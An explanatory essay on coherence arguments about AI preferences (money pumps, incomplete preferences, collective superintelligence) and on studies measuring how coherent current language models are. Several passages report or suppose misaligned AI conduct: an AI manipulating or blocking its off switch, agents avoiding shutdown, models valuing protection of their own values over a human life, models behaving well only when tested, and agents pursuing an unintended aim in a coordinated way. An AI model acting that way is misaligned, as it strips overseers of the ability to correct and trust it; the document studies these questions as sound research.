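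The policy needed one correction. Suppose an agent turns down £40 in favour of a ticket with an even chance of £100, and the ticket loses. If someone now offers £39 for the losing ticket, the agent must refuse under the policy, because £39 is worse than the £40 it turned down. After a reader raised a case like this, Thornley agreed to restrict the policy to cases where the agent hasn't since learned the result of a gamble. Another reader noted that the agent must keep using memory to track what it has turned down.

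### Whether past options matter

Gustafsson still argues that incomplete preferences are irrational. On his view, the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still get. Once the agent has the album, the egg without a fee is no longer available, so it would be rational to take the egg minus a dollar. But making both swaps is irrational, and Gustafsson holds that any irrational series of choices includes at least one irrational choice. Since the second swap is rational, the first must be irrational. A rational agent must therefore keep the egg whenever giving it up would lead to a choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar. Gustafsson uses this requirement to build a second money pump, in which a rational agent must take every step towards the loss.

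Thornley replies that Gustafsson is trying to show what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction. To make that prediction, we would have to assume that advanced agents will ignore options they have already passed up. An agent that follows Thornley's policy considers those options, and has good reason to, because the policy protects it from losses.

A reader of the post found Gustafsson's requirement implausible even as a claim about rationality. Suppose you have a gap between apples and bananas. You can take a banana now, or you can wait and then choose between an apple and a slightly worse banana. Under the requirement, you must take the banana now, because you might later pick the worse banana. If you were indifferent between the fruits, even a tiny risk of that would be enough to settle the choice. But when you have a gap, a small improvement in the apple wouldn't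 settle it, so it is odd that a tiny risk should.

Yudkowsky replied more bluntly in the comments that whenever an agent has no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. But he treats a gap in preferences as indifference, and an agent that remembers giving up the egg does have a reason to object. He also suggested that Thornley's exceptions were like a rock, which is never dominated because it doesn't want anything, and he asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that was incoherent but not dominated.

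We can meet that request with several identical copies of the egg and album agent. If we offer each copy a choice between the egg with a dollar, the plain egg and the album, some take the egg with a dollar and some take the album, but none take the plain egg. If we offer other copies only the plain egg and the album, some take each. One utility function could explain all these choices only if the album were worth exactly as much as the egg both with and without the dollar. Yet no copy pays a dollar for its own egg, and the example doesn't limit how clever the copies are.

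The example uses fresh copies because an agent with a long history might behave differently. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, pointed out that Thornley's agent becomes more constrained as it remembers more choices, so its preferences might eventually look complete. Thornley told another reader that this might take a very long time or never happen. An agent that has chosen the egg over the album must also choose the egg over a damaged album, but it can still be undecided between the egg and an album with a dollar inside.

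### Whether the gaps would close

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, used to think that gaps in an agent's preferences were harmless. His example in *Why Subagents?* (2019) was an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy. He changed his mind in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with David Lorell. They argue that an agent with gaps can do strictly better by its original preferences if it commits in advance to more complete ones.

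We can think of the agent as a committee of two members, each with a veto, where one wants eggs and the other wants albums. Tomorrow a dealer will offer either three albums for one egg or three eggs for one album, with equal probability. If the members wait for the offer, one of them will veto it. If they agree today to accept whichever offer comes, both can expect to gain, because an even chance of losing one egg or winning three is worth one egg on average, and the same is true for albums. The committee will then trade an egg for albums if that offer comes, which it would never have done before the agreement.

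Thornley objected, in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only agents that judge each trade in isolation and refuse it if any of their utility functions ranks the new option lower. An agent that compared whole plans could plan to accept either offer, since both utility functions rank that plan above refusing. It would get the benefit without changing its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell later published *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, but a theorem about a toy setting can't establish how an agent will behave in a richer one.

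Sami Petersen formalized the planning approach in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). (He is not the Petersen who wrote *Superintelligence as superethical*.) Under his rule, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it now and picks any that was not strictly worse than another at an earlier point. He proves that an agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The proofs don't require full transitivity, only that the agent's preferences never form a cycle that includes a strict preference.

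He also argues that an agent that follows the rule would not gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, if it knows which choices it might face. He compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay.

Choices that the agent didn't foresee are harder to handle, and some gaps in its preferences can close when it faces them. Sami Petersen proves a limit on this. Suppose the agent's options fall into groups, and it can compare any two options in the same group but never two from different groups. The agent will then always remain free to choose at least one option from each group. If eggs are one group and albums another, it can stay undecided between the best egg and the best album however many trades it makes. The proof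 doesn't cover cases that combine unforeseen choices with chance events.

Wentworth disagreed, replying that an agent that chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it will behave from then on as if its preferences were complete, and that its behaviour is what matters. He was thinking of Thornley's proposal to use gaps to build an AI that doesn't interfere with its own off switch. The AI would have a gap between being shut down at one time and being shut down at another, so it would have no reason to spend resources on changing the time. Wentworth worried that such an AI might, at the start, choose a plan that involved getting someone to press the switch or stopping them from pressing it.

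Sami Petersen answered that the proposal includes further conditions to rule out such plans, and that a single choice doesn't reveal a complete set of preferences. An agent that picks the album today, when it could have had the egg with a dollar, might pick the egg with a dollar if it faced the same choice again. Both could be right, because Wentworth is describing how an agent behaves after it has settled on a plan, and Petersen is describing which plans it could have settled on. We would need to know about both for an off switch.

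### Gambles without complete preferences

Rationality still constrains the choices of an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets an egg and which gets an album. If it lands heads, the egg goes in the left box and the album in the right, and if it lands tails, the reverse. She then adds a dollar to the left box. Which box should an agent choose if it neither prefers one of the two items nor is indifferent between them?

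If the agent could see inside the boxes, it would have no preference between them however the coin had landed, because an extra dollar isn't enough to make it prefer one prize to the other. That suggests it may take either box. But before it looks, the left box offers an even chance of the egg or the album, plus a dollar, and the right box offers the same without the dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that in cases like this a rational agent must prefer the gamble with the extra dollar. Their principle is that one gamble is better than another if it offers the same chances, but of outcomes the agent prefers.

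An agent with a set of utility functions reaches the same answer if it compares expected utilities, since the left box scores higher on every function in the set. This requirement is weaker than maximising a single expected utility, but it still rules out some wasteful choices. It also seems easy for a capable agent to meet when the gambles are this simple.

### Which axioms survive as predictions

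Even if every violation of the axioms exposed an agent to some possible loss, advanced agents might still violate some of them. Bales argues that protection against money pumps is worth less than it seems. To run a pump, someone has to know about the flaw in the agent's preferences, want to exploit it, and have the right goods to trade. Someone who wanted to exploit an AI could more easily lie to it or threaten it, and coherent preferences don't protect against either.

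The protection also has drawbacks. Developers could put the same effort into making the system better at its job, and an agent that represents the world in fine detail would need an unmanageable amount of computing to decide as if by expected utility. An AI with circular preferences might not want to remove the circle from its successors. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then a successor without the circle must lack one of these preferences. A successor that preferred A to C, for example, would use resources to get A when the original AI would rather have C.

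Bales notes that successful organisations tolerate the same flaw. Suppose a company's board chooses between three plans by majority vote. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y; Bob ranks them X, Y, Z; and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each director's preferences are consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many companies vote this way despite strong competition, presumably because money pumps rarely occur or because voting has other benefits. Bales therefore expects only that pressure to be competent will push AI systems closer to the axioms, mainly in situations they often meet that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

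Transitivity is the requirement that holds up best under this weaker standard. A circle of strict preferences about everyday goods is easy to exploit and fairly easy to notice. Some failures of transitivity that don't involve a circle can be exploited too. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C. Starting with C, it pays £1 to swap to B and £1 to swap to A, then accepts £1 to go back to C. It now has what it started with, but is £1 poorer. Thornley accepted this example when a reader offered it.

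Thornley resisted a version in which the agent has a gap between A and C. That agent might choose C over A, then pay £1 for B and another £1 for A, which it could have had for nothing. He pointed out that an agent that foresaw these trades would take A at the start. But he admitted that he had become less sure that advanced AIs would know their trades in advance, and that we may therefore have reason to expect them to have transitive preferences. This doubt also affects his own policy, because his proof assumes the same foresight. Agents with complete preferences need foresight too, however. Any agent that turns down A because it wrongly expects something better can end up with something worse.

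The prediction that a capable agent will satisfy independence is less secure. Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so they don't apply directly to an agent with gaps in its preferences. An agent can also escape the raffle pump if it foresees the second swap or commits itself to keeping the concert. The prediction is most plausible when the agent can't commit itself in advance and often makes gambles over things it can already rank.

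Bales reports that nobody has found a money pump for continuity that guarantees a loss. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.01%, or any smaller number. The agent gets a lower risk for its penny each time, even if paying looks foolish. Bales suggests that a well-meaning AI might behave like this if it regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. Fear of exploitation therefore gives us no reason to predict that such an AI would satisfy continuity, though continuity may be a convenient simplification in a model of it.

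Bales suspects the money pump succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, while Thornley thinks it fails. One of Thornley's readers suggested that the search for the most powerful possible agent would probably produce something close to an expected utility maximiser anyway, because such agents are a simple and natural type. That may be true, but it is a guess about how people will build AI and needs evidence from actual systems. Another reader suggested that an intelligent system might leave its preferences incomplete because ranking everything would take too much computation.

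An agent is most likely to close the gaps in its preferences where it makes the same kind of trade repeatedly. An AI that ran a delivery company would have to weigh fuel against time thousands of times a day, and if it did so inconsistently, it could waste both. It would have much less reason to work out how many wedding albums a Fabergé egg is worth.

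## How much coherence does Bostrom's superintelligence need?

Bostrom's definition sets a standard of performance and doesn't mention coherence. If a superintelligence has to be coherent, that must be because nothing incoherent could perform so well. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom remarks in passing that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain".

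The remark makes sense because the definition compares a superintelligence with people, who waste a lot through incoherence. Suppose a delivery company's human managers lose 20% of their budget to decisions that work against each other, and an AI system in the same job loses 2%. The system is still incoherent, but it is far better at the job than they are.

Despite the Dutch book argument, Bostrom similarly sees no strong general reason for an agent to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs.

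Bostrom does describe one situation in which an agent would gain a great deal from thinking better. The agent has open-ended goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence, which would let it shape the future as it liked. It would have a strong reason to remove any incoherence that slowed it down, but still no reason to remove incoherence that did it no harm.

### Whether any behaviour is incoherent

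Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that the requirement to maximise expected utility rules out no behaviour. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't restrict what an agent's preferences can be about, so an agent could have preferences about whole histories, meaning everything that has happened so far, including its own actions.

Take a robot that does nothing but twitch on the floor. For each history *h*, we can give a utility of 1 to the twitch the robot actually makes next, and 0 to everything else it could have done:

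$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot does } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The robot gets the highest possible score at every moment, so it maximises expected utility perfectly. The same trick works for a rock and for the agent that paid £3 to get back the option it started with, since we can say that the agent valued making those three trades in that order.

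On this reading everything is coherent, including every superintelligence. We can't infer from coherence that a superintelligence would make long-term plans or resist being switched off, because the same inference would apply to the twitching robot. Shah thought people would probably build AI systems with goals anyway, but the axioms don't support that prediction.

The claim has content only if we restrict what the utilities can attach to. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell assign value only to the final state. They point out that their result depends on this restriction, because if we could freely choose the rewards for earlier steps, any policy would be optimal for some set of rewards.

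Suppose a robot can end its day in the kitchen or the hall. It goes to the kitchen when it starts upstairs and to the hall when it starts in the garden, although both rooms are equally easy to reach each time. If only the final room matters, a single utility function can explain both choices only by valuing the rooms equally. A utility function that also takes the route into account can explain them without a tie, by ranking the kitchen higher when the robot starts upstairs and the hall higher when it starts in the garden.

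The restriction is hard to get right. If the "final state" includes a complete diary of the day, it contains as much detail as a history, and any behaviour is coherent again. But if it includes only where the agent ends up, some sensible behaviour looks irrational. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. She ended up where she started with less money, but she wanted to spend time in Paris.

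Bales accepts Shah's point and suggests two ways to find a better restriction. Researchers could study what current training methods produce, or they could argue that successful agents are likely to have fairly simple utility functions. Either way, the prediction would rest on evidence about AI that the theorem doesn't provide.

Bostrom's definition constrains behaviour more than the requirement to maximise some utility function does. The twitching robot isn't a superintelligence, because it doesn't do anything well. Even if it had a superb understanding of physics, it wouldn't perform better than a person at anything if that understanding never affected its twitching.

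### The pressure to become more coherent

Grace agrees that any behaviour could belong to a coherent agent. She denies that this makes coherence irrelevant, because an observer can invent preferences that fit an agent's behaviour even if its real preferences are different. If the real preferences conflict with each other, the agent may have a reason to change.

She compares this to two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to sit there. The other couple want to go out, but one wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but we expect the arguing couple to settle their disagreement eventually and drive off.

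In another of Grace's examples, an AI assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week, $1 more than for the original membership, and can't go to the morning classes. If the assistant wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, it is wasting $52 a year by its own standards.

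The assistant might notice this and change its own preferences. Its makers might fix it, or customers might switch to a less wasteful assistant. Grace thinks all of these put pressure on AI systems to become more coherent, provided they have something like preferences and someone can notice the conflict and act on it.

This pressure doesn't determine what the agent will end up wanting. Grace imagines a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. She expects it to settle on a fixed price of about twelve, not to suddenly want to ride a dolphin. That seems right, but the creature could also avoid waste in other ways. Suppose it buys a red ball for fifteen blue ones and later sells it for ten, losing five. A fixed price of twelve would have prevented both trades, but so would eleven or fourteen. Thornley's policy would have prevented the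 loss without a fixed price, because a creature that remembered giving up fifteen blue balls would refuse to take ten.

The choice of repair matters more when preferences are circular. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can break the circle by reversing any one of these preferences:

| Preference it reverses | Ranking it ends up with |
|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C |
| A over B | B, C, A |
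| B over C | C, A, B |

All three rankings are coherent, and each puts a different option first. Grace admits that there may be no right way for an agent to correct its preferences. She also isn't sure that a truly incoherent creature should want to correct them.

Pressure from an agent's makers can change even a coherent agent. An AI that will pay more for red balls on Tuesdays can be coherent if it cares what day it is. But suppose its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and on Tuesday the AI buys one for $15. The two of them together could have done better, so the owner has a reason to change the AI. The change would bring its preferences closer to the owner's, which coherence alone wouldn't do.

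Grace expects more coherent agents will usually pursue their goals more forcefully. If two people want to go to different places and keep taking turns driving, they will make less progress towards either place than one driver would. So she thinks the pressure towards coherence also tends to increase risk, at least weakly.

She doesn't claim to know how strong it is. Many people still violate the independence axiom in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, even though our species has had hundreds of thousands of years to improve. This is only weak evidence about AI, since engineers can change a system much faster than evolution can change a species. Grace notes that computers have already done things that took humans that long.

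### Coherence within a task

The pressure also has to overcome the drawbacks of becoming coherent, and Bales thinks these probably outweigh the benefit of full protection against money pumps. He also suggests that intelligence could make coherence harder. Researchers have observed that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory, while humans break them in various ways. One possible reason is that intelligent creatures notice more differences between their options, so they have more preferences to keep consistent.

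An animal that chooses between five foods has only ten sets of three in which its preferences could form a circle, while an agent with 1,000 options has about 166 million. Bales doesn't regard this argument as decisive, and a more intelligent agent would presumably also be better at finding such circles in its preferences.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) builds on Bales and on critics of the completeness axiom to argue that if capable AI doesn't have to maximise expected utility, developers are free to build systems that don't. The paper proposes AI tools that are only *locally coherent*, meaning that a tool's preferences would be consistent within a particular task or context, but no single utility function would cover everything it did. People are a bit like this, since the same person has different goals and obligations as a parent and as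 an employee.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see two advantages. First, a person may have no settled preference between two careers, and an AI that insisted on ranking them might push her towards one before she had made up her mind. Second, formal studies have found that agents would seek power or avoid being shut down under many different utility functions, whereas a tool with limited aims might not.

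Local coherence can be wasteful where tasks overlap. Suppose one tool runs a company's vans and will spend up to £20 to save an hour of work, while another runs the warehouse and will spend up to £50. The warehouse tool pays £50 to save an hour on the same day that the van tool turns down a chance to save one for £25. If the staff can do either job, the company has paid twice what it needed to for that hour. A superintelligence made up of such tools would have this problem repeatedly unless something coordinated them, though it could still be much better run than any human company.

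### A superintelligence that votes in circles

Bostrom judges a collective superintelligence by the performance of the whole. According to *Superintelligence 5*, such a system is especially good at work that it can divide into parts and do in parallel, and it can improve by adding members or organising them better. None of this requires the members to want the same things.

Imagine a collective with three subsystems, each much better than any human team at science and engineering. The collective has to choose its next big project, which could be a reactor (A), a vaccine (B) or a telescope (C). It decides by majority vote, and the subsystems rank the projects like this:

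| Subsystem | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Subsystems 1 and 3 prefer the reactor to the vaccine, so A beats B by two votes to one. B beats C with the votes of 1 and 2, but C beats A with the votes of 2 and 3. This is a Condorcet cycle, the same pattern as on the company board that Bales discusses. A utility function for the collective would have to give A a higher value than B, B a higher value than C, and C a higher value than A, which is impossible.

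The collective can still be superintelligent. It could build any of the three projects faster and better than people, and the cycle doesn't make its engineering worse. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* explains that companies fall short of Bostrom's standard, so their success shows only that groups can be useful despite voting in ways that allow cycles, not that they can be superintelligent.

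Although each subsystem has consistent preferences, no single ranking of the projects explains the choices of the collective as a whole. Someone might object that this is disagreement among the members, not incoherence. But to predict what the collective will do, we need to know about its choices as a whole.

The cycle wastes resources if the collective can keep reopening its decision. Suppose it has started on the reactor and changing projects takes two months. A member proposes the telescope, which wins by two votes to one. Another proposes the vaccine, which beats the telescope, and then someone proposes the reactor again, which beats the vaccine. After three changes the collective is back where it started and has lost six months. An outsider could also make money from the collective by charging a fee for each change.

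The cycle does no harm if the collective votes only once or has enough resources to build all three. The collective can also limit the harm by setting an agenda. For example, it could vote between the reactor and the vaccine, then between the winner and the telescope, and treat the result as final. The reactor would win the first vote and the telescope the second, so the collective would build the telescope without wasteful changes of plan.

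But the order of the votes decides the winner. If the first vote is between the vaccine and the telescope, the vaccine wins and then loses to the reactor. Clever subsystems would anticipate this and vote strategically. Under the original agenda, subsystem 1 can work out that a vote for the reactor will lead to the telescope, its last choice, so it would do better to vote for the vaccine, which would then beat the telescope. Strategic voting changes the winner, but the winner still depends on the agenda, so whoever sets the agenda has a lot of power over what the collective does.

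A fixed rule could work without giving anyone that power. The collective might choose its first project by lottery and switch only if all three subsystems want to. Subsystem 1 will then block any switch away from the reactor, subsystem 2 any switch away from the vaccine, and subsystem 3 any switch away from the telescope. Under this rule the collective's preferences have gaps instead of cycles, because no project is better than another in every subsystem's view. However, a single subsystem could keep a bad project going after the other two had found good reasons to stop.

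### What long plans require

The members of a collective with a rule like this can disagree about which project is best, as long as the collective keeps working on the same project long enough to finish it. A single agent with a long plan also needs to stay with one project. If it lays the foundations for a reactor and then decides it wants a telescope, it has probably wasted the foundations.

Suppose a plan has ten stages, and there is a 10% chance that the agent's goal will change between one stage and the next. If any change ruins the plan, the chance of finishing is

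$$0.9^9 \approx 0.39$$

Cutting the risk of a change to 1% raises this to about 91%. But longer plans need more stable goals. With a hundred stages, a 1% risk gives only a 37% chance of finishing, and the agent would have to cut the risk to 0.1% to get back to 91%.

These figures are too pessimistic if the agent can reuse its earlier work. Bostrom argues that resources and better technology are useful for a very wide range of final goals. An agent that had spent years collecting steel and computers could still use most of them after its goal changed. The change would do the most damage to the parts of its plan that were specialised for the old goal.

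Beliefs have to be stable in a similar way. If the part of a system that designs the reactor believes the site is 50 metres wide, and the part that pours the concrete believes it is 40, the building won't fit. Both parts can revise the figure when they measure the site again, as long as they end up using the same number. They don't have to know every logical consequence of what they believe.

None of this requires one utility function for every situation. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* describes someone who values both dogs and diamonds. This person can make sensible large-scale plans without wasting resources that could bring more of either, even if how they weigh dogs against diamonds varies by context.

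Goals don't have to last forever either. Bostrom thinks agents generally have a reason to protect their final goals from change, but he allows for exceptions. An agent might drop part of a complicated goal because that part took a lot of memory to store and would hardly ever affect a decision. Or it might make keeping its promises a final goal, so that others would trust it enough to make deals. How long a goal needs to last depends on the work. A superintelligence whose projects each took a week could change its goals every month and still finish most of its projects, but one building a reactor over ten years would need either a lasting goal or a rule that kept it building.

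## How coherent are current AI models?

Current AI models are coherent in some ways and not in others. When a model gets a hard question wrong, it often gives a different wrong answer each time it is asked. When researchers ask large models to choose between pairs of outcomes, the models rarely prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but their choices depend partly on what kind of text they are writing. Their moral verdicts often change when the same story is told from another point of view.

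Most of this evidence concerns large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and write their answers a word or so at a time. None of them is a superintelligence. Each study measures only one or two of the five kinds of coherence, so a model that is more coherent in one study may not be more coherent in another.

### Errors that vary between attempts

The hot mess idea began with a 2023 survey of expert opinion. Sohl-Dickstein asked one group to rank AI models, animals, people and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group to rank them by coherence. The second group tended to rank entities as less coherent if the first group ranked them as more intelligent.

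Critics replied that the survey's idea of coherence mixed up having a simple aim with having parts that don't work against each other. A thermostat has a simpler aim than Google, so it will seem more coherent even if Google's departments all work smoothly together.

*The Hot Mess of AI* measures how consistent a model is between attempts, rather than relying on opinions. An LLM usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The researchers, working in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic in summer 2025, put each question to a model at least 30 times. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models in sizes up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software,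 and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

The software tasks, in which automatic tests check the model's code after each attempt, show how error splits into squared bias and variance. Suppose there is one test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the model passes it in eight attempts out of ten. Its average score is 0.8, which is 0.2 short of perfect, so its squared bias is 0.04. The variance of its scores is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The total error is therefore 0.20, and 80% of it comes from variance.

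If the model had passed only twice in ten attempts, the squared bias would have been 0.64 and the variance still 0.16, so error-incoherence would have been 20%. With a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so it goes up as the model improves. With many tests, it depends on the pattern of failures. For example, a model that always passes nine tests and always fails the tenth has an error-incoherence of zero.

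The same thing can happen over a whole set of questions, as these invented numbers show:

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Stronger | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 75% |

The stronger model has a fifth of the error and varies less between attempts, yet its error-incoherence is three times as high.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

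The models in the study write out their reasoning before they answer. Questions with longer reasoning on average had higher error-incoherence, across all the tasks and leading models the researchers measured. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. The researchers found the same pattern in the software tasks when they counted actions instead of words.

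The results for model size are less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general knowledge questions at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend is noisy. Bias on the hardest questions fell faster than variance, as in the invented table.

The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but a larger share of their remaining error came from variance, because they had learned where to go faster than they had learned to get there reliably.

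Averaging several answers reduces error-incoherence. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging six answers from the stronger model in the table would reduce its variance from 0.06 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 75% to 33%. But an AI agent that acts in the world often can't average its actions, such as the emails it sends to a customer.

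*The Hot Mess of AI* concludes that future AI failures may look more like accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. The researchers' summary of the paper gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The researchers make an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. A model that learned such a goal well would make consistent errors, and its errors might become more consistent as it improved.

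### Objections to the hot mess

Critics on the forum LessWrong objected that error-incoherence is weak evidence of what a model's goals are. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001. Its error-incoherence is 99.9%, but it hardly ever makes a mistake. It could carry out a long plan very well, even a harmful one.

A model that kept pursuing the same wrong outcome would show up in the measurements as biased, but only if it pursued that outcome during the test. A model that behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere would show little measured error from either bias or variance.

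Another critic argued that long attempts produce more varied answers than short ones because of the questions, rather than because longer reasoning makes a model less coherent. For example, a question might have four possible answers, where a short argument supports A but only long arguments support B, C or D. Long attempts would then end in a wider range of answers, whichever model was reasoning.

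This is a good objection to the claim that long reasoning causes inconsistency. It matters less to someone who only wants to know what to expect from a model on a long task, because longer reasoning is still correlated with inconsistency.

Critics also complained that the paper overemphasized the cases where larger models were more incoherent, when in many comparisons error-incoherence fell with size or hardly changed. In their summary, the researchers now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which seems fair.

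### How long models can stay on task

The previous section argued that long plans need goals and beliefs that last. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures something close to this with a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, it had put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, although it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

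Suppose a task has one step per minute and a single mistake ruins it. A model that completes one-hour tasks half the time has about a 1.1% chance of making a mistake at each step. To do as well on 16-hour tasks, it would have to cut that chance to about 0.07%. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so they don't need to be quite so reliable at each step.

Longer horizons are compatible with the hot mess findings because horizons grow when a model makes fewer errors in total, while error-incoherence describes the errors that remain. A horizon also doesn't measure whether a model fails the same tasks every time. A model that always completes half of the tasks and always fails the other half has an error-incoherence of zero, while one that completes each task on half of its attempts has an error-incoherence of 50%.

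METR also reported in August 2026 that a large group of OpenAI agents had pursued an unintended aim in a sustained and coordinated way. So at least some failures of current systems are much more organised than that of the distracted power plant operator.

### Choices between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the preferences of 23 LLMs were consistent enough for a utility function to describe. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to pick the first.

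Because a model doesn't always make the same choice, they gave each outcome a range of utilities instead of a single number. If outcome *x* has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, the chance that the model picks it over *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard bell curve's running total, which turns the gap between the utilities into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found the utilities that best fitted some of each model's choices, then used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

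Larger models had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Among the largest models, less than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a circle, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random between each pair. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires.

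Mazeika and colleagues also asked models questions without fixed options, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is far more often than chance, but in many cases they named something else.

The evidence for complete preferences is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model as having more complete preferences if it chooses more decisively, but they told it to answer only "A" or "B". An agent with a preferential gap would also have to pick one, and researchers couldn't detect the gap from its answer without also testing a slightly improved version of one option.

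Some of the preferences are consistent but alarming. The fitted utilities implied that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also assigned lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This is evidence about whether their goals are stable over time, but only from stated preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show current models resisting changes to their values.

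### Whether the preferences survive a new context

The preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found persisted through translation into seven languages and small changes in wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested a bigger change by varying the task the model was doing when it chose. They asked five models to compare 50 outcomes in a neutral setting and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Each model made 122,500 choices.

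The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation between rankings of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But on average 61% of outcomes moved significantly in at least one comparison between contexts, and the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed much more. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was about 2.5 times the lowest.

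Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model, was also the most sensitive. For six of the seven world regions tested, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it wrote a school essay, but never in the neutral setting.

Rewording a question seems to affect a model's choices less than changing the context. In a related test, Trhlik and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to compare countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. A new context significantly changed its choices in 22 of 60 comparisons, while a paraphrase did so in only 3 of 30.

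As with the robot that chose between the kitchen and the hall, whether this counts as incoherence depends on whether a utility function may take context into account. If only outcomes should matter, the model is wasting resources, like the company that priced an hour of work differently in its van and warehouse tools. The models have something like the local coherence that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommended, but nobody chose the boundaries between contexts.

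A model's stated preferences may also have little effect on its work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the earlier result with seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices the researchers had set aside. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The instructions promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition. Other LLMs judged pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcome.

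| Difference between the two sets of instructions | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make an effort, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. The second shows that the models could have done better work and that the judges would have noticed. So a model can rank outcomes very consistently without trying any harder to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

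There is an innocent explanation, since a conscientious translator does the same work whichever charity gets the prize money. But the preferences would then be a poor guide to behavior at work, which is what safety researchers want to predict.

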